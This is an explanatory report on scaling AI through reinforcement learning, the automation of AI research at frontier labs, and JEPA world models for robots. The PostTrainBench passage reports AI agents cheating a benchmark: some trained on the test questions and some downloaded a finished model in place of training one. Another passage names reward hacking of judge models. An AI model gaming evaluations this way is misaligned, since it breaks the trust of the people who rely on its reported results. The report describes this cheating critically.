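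1. The training software gives the model a question with a known answer, such as a competition maths problem, and asks it to write out its reasoning before its final answer.
2. The model makes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random.
3. A simple program compares each final answer with the answer key or, for a coding problem, runs the code against a set of tests. Nothing grades the reasoning.
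4. The software converts each reward into an advantage, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

If four of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. (This leaves out a second reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the proper format.) Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

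DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of good reasoning, but its answers grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches when one failed.

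This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added human-friendly examples and further rounds of training. Guo and colleagues think that the pretrained model already had most of the potential, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute brought it out. If so, reinforcement learning builds on the older kind of scaling rather than replacing it.

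### More compute at answer time

Developers also spend more compute each time a model answers. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 100 times as much compute as one that answers in 100 tokens. Developers can also have the model try several times and take the most common answer. This raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

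In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, extra reasoning let models complete many more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network, managed more than 100. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, managed more than 2,100. Reasoning before each answer also stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones, which making models larger had not done. But taking a vote among several quick answers did not reproduce the benefit of a larger model.

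Extra reasoning helps much less on easy problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97% on basic maths at both medium and high effort, but used more tokens at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored one point higher when allowed to reason, but lost that point at the largest reasoning budget. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement, so these results show that extra reasoning can be wasteful but provide little evidence about its effect on hard problems.

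### How far the training carries over

Much paid work has no set of correct answers to check a model's output against. This would not matter much, and the case for scaling would be far stronger, if training on maths and code made a model better at everything else.

DeepSeek's tests of intermediate versions of R1 suggest that only some of the improvement carries over. During the stage that concentrated on reasoning problems, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to another model's, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and the score on the similar Arena-Hard fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The big gain in conversation came in the last stage, when DeepSeek also rewarded the model for replies that a second network judged helpful, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

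These stages differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only which prompts they used and where the reward came from. The reward came from either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score whole replies.

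| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (maths) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths practice clearly improved conversation, though some of the rise from 4.3 may come from an untrained model learning to answer questions at all. The improvement levelled off well below what chat training achieved. More checkable questions do not seem to be the solution, since a model that another group trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Surprisingly, training on chat, without answer keys, helped with maths almost as much as maths training did.

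The models in these studies were small, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. They answered one message at a time, and another language model judged the answers. Larger models might generalise better, but writing a pleasant and useful reply is a fairly easy open-ended task. Neither study tested anything like running a negotiation or choosing a research direction, where the outcome may not be known for months.

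The obvious approach is to train a model to judge tasks that a program can't check. *Writing-Zero* (2025) does this for creative writing, with a model that critiques and compares two texts, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses rubrics, or lists of marking criteria. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. DeepSeek used its preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to hacking. Guo and colleagues call scaling this method to tasks without a reliable reward "an open challenge".

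### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. By one estimate in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?* (first published in 2022 and later revised), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They projected that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. Training small models on more text than the rule recommends brings that date closer.

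The usual reply is synthetic data, which is training material produced by models. Reinforcement learning is already a form of this. DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts came from only about 208,000 different questions, and people supplied the questions and answer keys but none of the reasoning. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, and they reasoned better than the ordinary versions. Both methods need a checker or a stronger model to separate good output from bad. Without one, a model's errors go into its successor's training data. Synthetic data is therefore a good answer to the data shortage in maths and programming, where answers can be checked, but a much weaker one in history or management.

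The re-estimated formula suggests that the shortage of human text may matter less than it seems. After 300 trillion tokens, finite data would account for only about 0.01 of the loss, so more human text could hardly improve the model's predictions. This estimate extends the formula hundreds of times beyond the data it was fitted to, and even a tiny fall in loss might be worth having. Still, it suggests that further large gains would have to come mostly from sources other than more human text.

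### Doubts about reaching AGI

Many researchers accept that scaling works but doubt that it leads to AGI. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Progress since then has been fast. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat what they have read, and other benchmarks also show steep gains. It is unclear whether the majority was wrong, because the question did not define "current approach". People who took it to mean only larger pretrained models could say that reinforcement learning was the missing ingredient, while those who counted reinforcement learning as part of it could say that scaling is succeeding.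 Astra combines a huge training run with several other changes, so we can't tell from its scores which of them caused the improvement. The respondents were also volunteers, and academics cannot afford large training runs, which may have affected their opinion of scaling.

The scaling law implied from the start that each gain would be more expensive than the last, and a common complaint is that progress is becoming too expensive. Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* notes that the leading companies still get better results from more compute and data, but pay more for each gain. With the law's original constants, halving the removable part of Chinchilla's loss takes about 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes a further increase of more than 100 times. Rising costs therefore don't show that scaling has broken down, though they could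 still end it if investors lose patience.

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues more broadly in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He denies that more of the same is the best use of the next billion dollars, but not that a larger model would be better. DeepSeek-R1 supports him to some extent, since the jump from 15.6% to 77.9% came from a change of method on the same pretrained network, although the new method then became a target for scaling too.

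Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, went further at Davos in January 2026, arguing that language models succeed because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said these models can pass a bar exam but can't predict the consequences of actions in the real world, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot. The robot example is only partly relevant if AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, because a system could do that without being able to do housework. His claim about prediction is a more serious objection. Success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on prediction, so Astra's score is evidence against his claim in simple artificial worlds, though not in physical ones.

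LeCun and Sutskever have each raised at least a billion dollars on the premise that the leading companies are missing something, but those companies have raised far more for their own approach. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and most of the case against scaling rests on arguments about what intelligence requires.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which pursues scaling as hard as almost any other lab, but he remains undecided about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and that there was a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. At Davos he also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, which is a separate estimate. He did not derive either number from a model, so they are best read as the judgement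 of someone who has seen a great deal of unpublished research.

Hassabis has named specific gaps, which Kahn lists as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Reinforcement learning and longer answers have clearly improved reasoning, but they help less with continual learning. OpenAI may have similar doubts, as it recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

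## How far have laboratories automated AI research?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and manage many of their experiments. People still choose the research questions and often have to step in before an agent finishes a long task. Several developers want to automate the rest too, because a system that could do AI research might discover what present systems lack, which Hassabis thinks may be one or two big ideas.

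### Why start with AI research?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies may automate AI research before most other work. The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and companies have unmatched records of how their own staff do it. Automating it would also give them a big advantage over rivals. If systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The paper is largely a warning, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are working to automate AI research.

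Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents are already good at that kind of work. An obvious objection is that the work left to humans, choosing which problems deserve attention, matters most. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may never produce that kind of judgement, but replies that a researcher who delegates everything else can still direct far more work than before.

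I find no contradiction between the two positions if the aim is faster research, but AGI is a harder case.

 

An automated researcher could be excellent at training neural networks but poor at law or medicine. This route would lead to AGI only if the researcher's skills carried over to other fields or it invented a system more general than itself. Anthropic expects the skills to carry over to the rest of science.

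Self-improving AI is the main project of the neolab Recursive Superintelligence, while OpenAI and Anthropic pursue it alongside running large businesses. The result would be convincing if a model designed a successor that outperformed a human-designed model trained with the same compute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have done this. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and writes that "we are not there yet".

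### The six phases of the work

"AI research" covers many jobs, and agents are much better at some than others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier developer into six phases and more than 60 tasks. It is modelled on O*NET, a database that economists use to study which parts of American jobs machines can do. O*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague to be much use here, since its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

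The last column of this table combines evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and published experiments.

| Phase | Work it includes | What agents do now |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Very little |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Propose experiments on problems that people have chosen |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write most of the code |
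| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch runs, trace faults and fix many of them |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and outside work | Interpret results and suggest next steps, unreliably |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Draft write-ups, including whole papers |

Epoch also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. At 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch admits that its ratings are subjective. It also points out that future systems might do research differently from humans, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out what mattered.

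OpenAI and Anthropic adopted different parts of this scheme. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase, and Anthropic used the scale from 0 to 5. Each company also chose its own target and measured its own progress, so their headline figures can't be compared.

### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had set a deadline of September 2026 for the intern and a target of March 2028 for a more capable "automated AI researcher", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system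 may receive, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the deadline.

The most quoted figure in the announcement is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the running time of all the agents in its research organisation, divided it into eight-hour days and compared the result with human workdays. Before June 2026, the agents' total was lower than the human total.

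This figure measures how much agents are used. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem, and a researcher may run several agents on the same question. eWeek similarly says that 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Spending also suggests heavy use. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

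OpenAI's breakdown by phase is more informative about what the agents do. In January most of their output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Researchers also seem to need less help from each other. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

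OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether other agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and counted only those whose real outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups from January to July. Tasks with a clear outcome may well be easier than the rest, because a vague question, such as why a model behaves oddly, often has no agreed answer to check.

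People intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and needed help with 55% of their successes (both numbers are invented), they would have completed only about 32% of the tasks alone. OpenAI does not distinguish brief corrections from interventions that saved the task, so some interventions may have been trivial. But the intern's definition includes tasks of several days, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

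OpenAI's claim is therefore believable on its own terms, since an intern needs supervision. It is weaker evidence that the automated researcher will arrive by March 2028, because that system would presumably have to make many more of the decisions itself.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. The figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It probably slightly underestimates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

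The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't mean that real training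 runs would become 52 times faster, but the comparison with people is fair and the improvement between models is large.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents more autonomy to study whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

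Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement directly. It selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

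In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how compute is divided. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and scored the work on Epoch's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March.

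More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. At least 64% was at the middle level, where a person still directs the work closely. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% at level 4 as "autonomously completed" with high-level supervision. This slightly overstates the autonomy, because at level 4 a person corrects the work along the way and approves the result. The rise over about six months is still steep, but the figures are a company's assessment of its own product, based on records that outsiders can't see.

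### Tests with published methods

Published experiments are smaller, but other researchers can examine how they worked. These experiments suggest that success depends heavily on whether a program can score the result.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov and colleagues in 2025, shows what agents can do with such a program. A person supplies working code and an evaluator that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the system keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method researchers had used since 1969. It also improved a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In Epoch's taxonomy, it took over much of Design and Build, while people did the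 deciding by choosing the problem and writing the evaluator.

PostTrainBench, from March 2026, gives each agent a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. The agent chooses how to raise the model's score, and may search the web, collect data and run any experiments. Models trained by the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow goals. One trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%.

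Neither comparison is quite fair, because the developers spent far more than ten hours on their versions and needed them to be good at many things at once. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old. The cheating may be the more lasting finding. Some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model instead of training one. A research group that delegated this kind of work would need to spend human time checking how its agents got their scores.

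The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, carries out nearly the whole research cycle. It generates an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the experiments, analyses the results and drafts a paper. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Chan and colleagues call this "an early proof of concept", which seems about right because workshops accept preliminary work that the main conference would reject, and people chose which papers to submit.

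Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But they are also the people most likely to notice when a competent-looking paper has missed the point, which a workshop reviewer with only an hour might overlook.

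### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose that a research project takes ten weeks, and that agents then make the coding eight times faster.

| Stage | Before (weeks) | Faster coding | Faster coding, twice the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 2 | 2 | 2 |
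| Reviewing code | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Overall speed | 1× | 1.36× | 1.19× |

Even if coding took no time, the project would still take seven weeks, a speed-up of 1.43 times. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The last column also includes the extra time needed to review more code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and it also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. In a measured example of Amdahl's law, AlphaEvolve made one set of calculations used in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%.

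Extra experiments bring smaller gains because a sensible team tries its best ideas first. If three of its first ten experiments work and only one of the next ten does, doubling the number of experiments produces a third more successes. The team also needs compute for every experiment. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the increase isn't all due to agents.

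A better measure is how fast the finished models improve. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, outside researchers estimated this using about 11 weeks of access to internal data that included unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

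Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimate came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already warned about such surveys. A twelvefold gain for individuals is still consistent with a twofold gain for the company, because if agents made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

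A doubling is more than some well-informed people had expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these trends, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

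Other researchers have to take much of METR's estimate on trust because they cannot check the calculation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which is a reasonable motive for withholding them.

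METR gives two reasons why the doubling may be too high. The benchmark index behind it favours tasks that are easy to verify, which agents learn fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's interviews also support the companies' own description of how they work. Anthropic's researchers said that they use Claude mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of progress, though there are signs they will soon play a larger role.

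## Do machines need to learn a model of the physical world?

Yann LeCun's main objection to language models is that they lack a model of how the world responds to actions, and he doubts that any amount of text can supply one. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks language models are a dead end.

In Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), LeCun defines a world model as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". In the same article, Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a robot picking up a coffee mug. The robot has to deal with the shape of the mug, the movement of its own hand and the contact between them. Hebert thinks this is much harder than predicting the next word.

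Planning almost certainly requires some ability to predict what an action will do, but researchers disagree over whether a network can learn to predict this from text alone. The answer also matters for office work, since Transformer reports that supporters of world models blame a poor grasp of cause and effect for language models' unreliability on long tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes its models will eventually simulate cause and effect outside the physical world as well.

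### Pixels or encodings

The term "world model" covers two quite different kinds of system. One kind, which includes Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates pixels. Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. The scenes last only a few minutes, and an agent can't do anything much more complicated than walk and jump.

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has a similar generator called the Real-Time Frame Model. The company concedes that both systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it. Its main product, Marble, partly fixes this by creating persistent 3D worlds that users can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. The chip maker AMD agreed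 to buy World Labs in September 2026, partly to learn what hardware such models will need, as CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports.

The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts an abstract description of the next scene rather than its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pixel generator has to predict every leaf on a tree, even though each leaf's exact movement is unpredictable and rarely matters to a robot. JEPA can ignore the leaves and predict where a thrown ball will go.

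The disadvantage is that people can't look at the prediction. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, points out that ordinary software can't interpret JEPA's output either. PAN 2, an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a compromise. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it, so users can compare the prediction with what happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

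### How JEPA learns

JEPA uses two networks. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an encoding, which is a long list of numbers. A predictor takes an encoding and an action and outputs another encoding. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a version for robots, in which each training example goes through four steps:

1. The encoder *E* encodes the present observation, *o*ₜ.
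2. The predictor *P* takes this encoding and the robot's action, *a*ₜ, and outputs a predicted encoding of the next observation.
3. The encoder encodes the observation that actually came next, *o*ₜ₊₁.
4. The training program measures the error, ‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖², and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

Suppose an encoding had only two numbers, the heights of the robot's hand and a cup in centimetres. The robot is holding the cup at (10, 10) and raises its hand by 5. If the predictor outputs (15, 13) and the next image is encoded as (15, 15), the error is 2², or 4. Adjusting the networks to reduce such errors would teach the predictor that a cup in the hand rises with the hand.

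Real encodings have no such labels, and they are not short. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 turns each image of about 197,000 numbers into an encoding of about 360,000. The encoding is larger than the image, but it is "abstract" in that it can leave out unpredictable detail.

Training can also reduce the error without teaching the model anything. If the encoder and predictor both output (0, 0) for every image, the error is zero. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. It can happen because JEPA's encoder produces the targets as well as the inputs, so training can make the targets trivially easy to predict. Pixel generators don't have this problem because their target is the actual next frame, which training can't change.

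To avoid collapse, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters are a running average of the main encoder's past parameters. The training program moves the predictions towards the targets, but it never adjusts the copy directly to reduce the error, so the targets change only slowly, through the average. This makes collapse unlikely in practice, but it is still possible because a constant output would have an error of zero.

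A newer method, SIGReg, adds a penalty to the error. The penalty is small when the encodings of many different observations form a round, bell-shaped cloud, and large when they all sit at one point. *LeWAM* (2026) uses a similar constraint to train the encoder and predictor together with a policy that controls the robot directly.

An encoding can avoid collapse and still describe the world incorrectly. In May 2026 David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a proof that a JEPA with SIGReg can recover, up to a rotation, the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and velocity. The proof applies only if those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the training data covers the possibilities evenly, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026).

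The exploration condition matters. Klindt and colleagues tested a simulated arm with two joints and measured how well the encoding recovered the joint angles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.95 when the arm positions were evenly spread, but it never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from a program steering the arm towards goals. This is a problem for robotics, because most recordings of robots are of goal-directed tasks.

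### Searching over imagined actions

A trained predictor does not choose actions by itself, so V-JEPA 2 adds a search. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder encodes along with the current camera image. The planning program draws 800 movements at random, runs the predictor on each one, and ranks them by how close the predicted encoding is to the encoding of the photograph.

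The program keeps the best candidates, draws 800 more from a distribution centred on them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot then makes the best movement, takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Researchers call the candidates "imagined" actions because the robot carries out only one of the 8,000. The procedure needs no reward during training, and a new task requires only a new photograph.

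Predicting encodings makes the search much faster. On the same graphics processor, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while a planner using Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* calls this a roughly 15-fold advantage, but the V-JEPA 2 planner tried ten times as many candidates, so it evaluated each one about 150 times faster. Some of that difference is due to size, since Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and V-JEPA 2's predictor had 300 million.

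### V-JEPA 2's robot tests

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, the encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any data on actions. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the networks predicted the encodings of the missing parts. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with data on how the arm moved. The recordings included failures and had no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

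They then tried the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded movements. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
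| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 was clearly better on most of the tasks that involved objects. In a smaller comparison in one of the laboratories, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. The results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the success rates are imprecise. With 13 successes in 20 trials, the true rate for placing the box could plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

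The robots also had a lot of help from people. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The planner switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of movements, so people had already done the long-term planning. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

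Another test bears more directly on LeCun's argument. The model was shown cooking videos that stopped one second before the next action, and it made five guesses at what that action would be. The right action was among them 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which relied on a large language model. So learning from video helped with prediction, but the test covered only kitchens, and accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

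### Results from 2026

AMI Labs has shown little of its own so far. When it launched in March, it had no product and no research result under its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The previous December, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that reportedly understands images about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models, with nearly three times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT does not consider matching those models a feat in itself.

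AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at its launch that the company "starts with fundamental research" and would not release a product within three months, as quoted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

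The most informative test of LeCun's idea this year came from Meta, his former employer. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept a V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and contained 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had.

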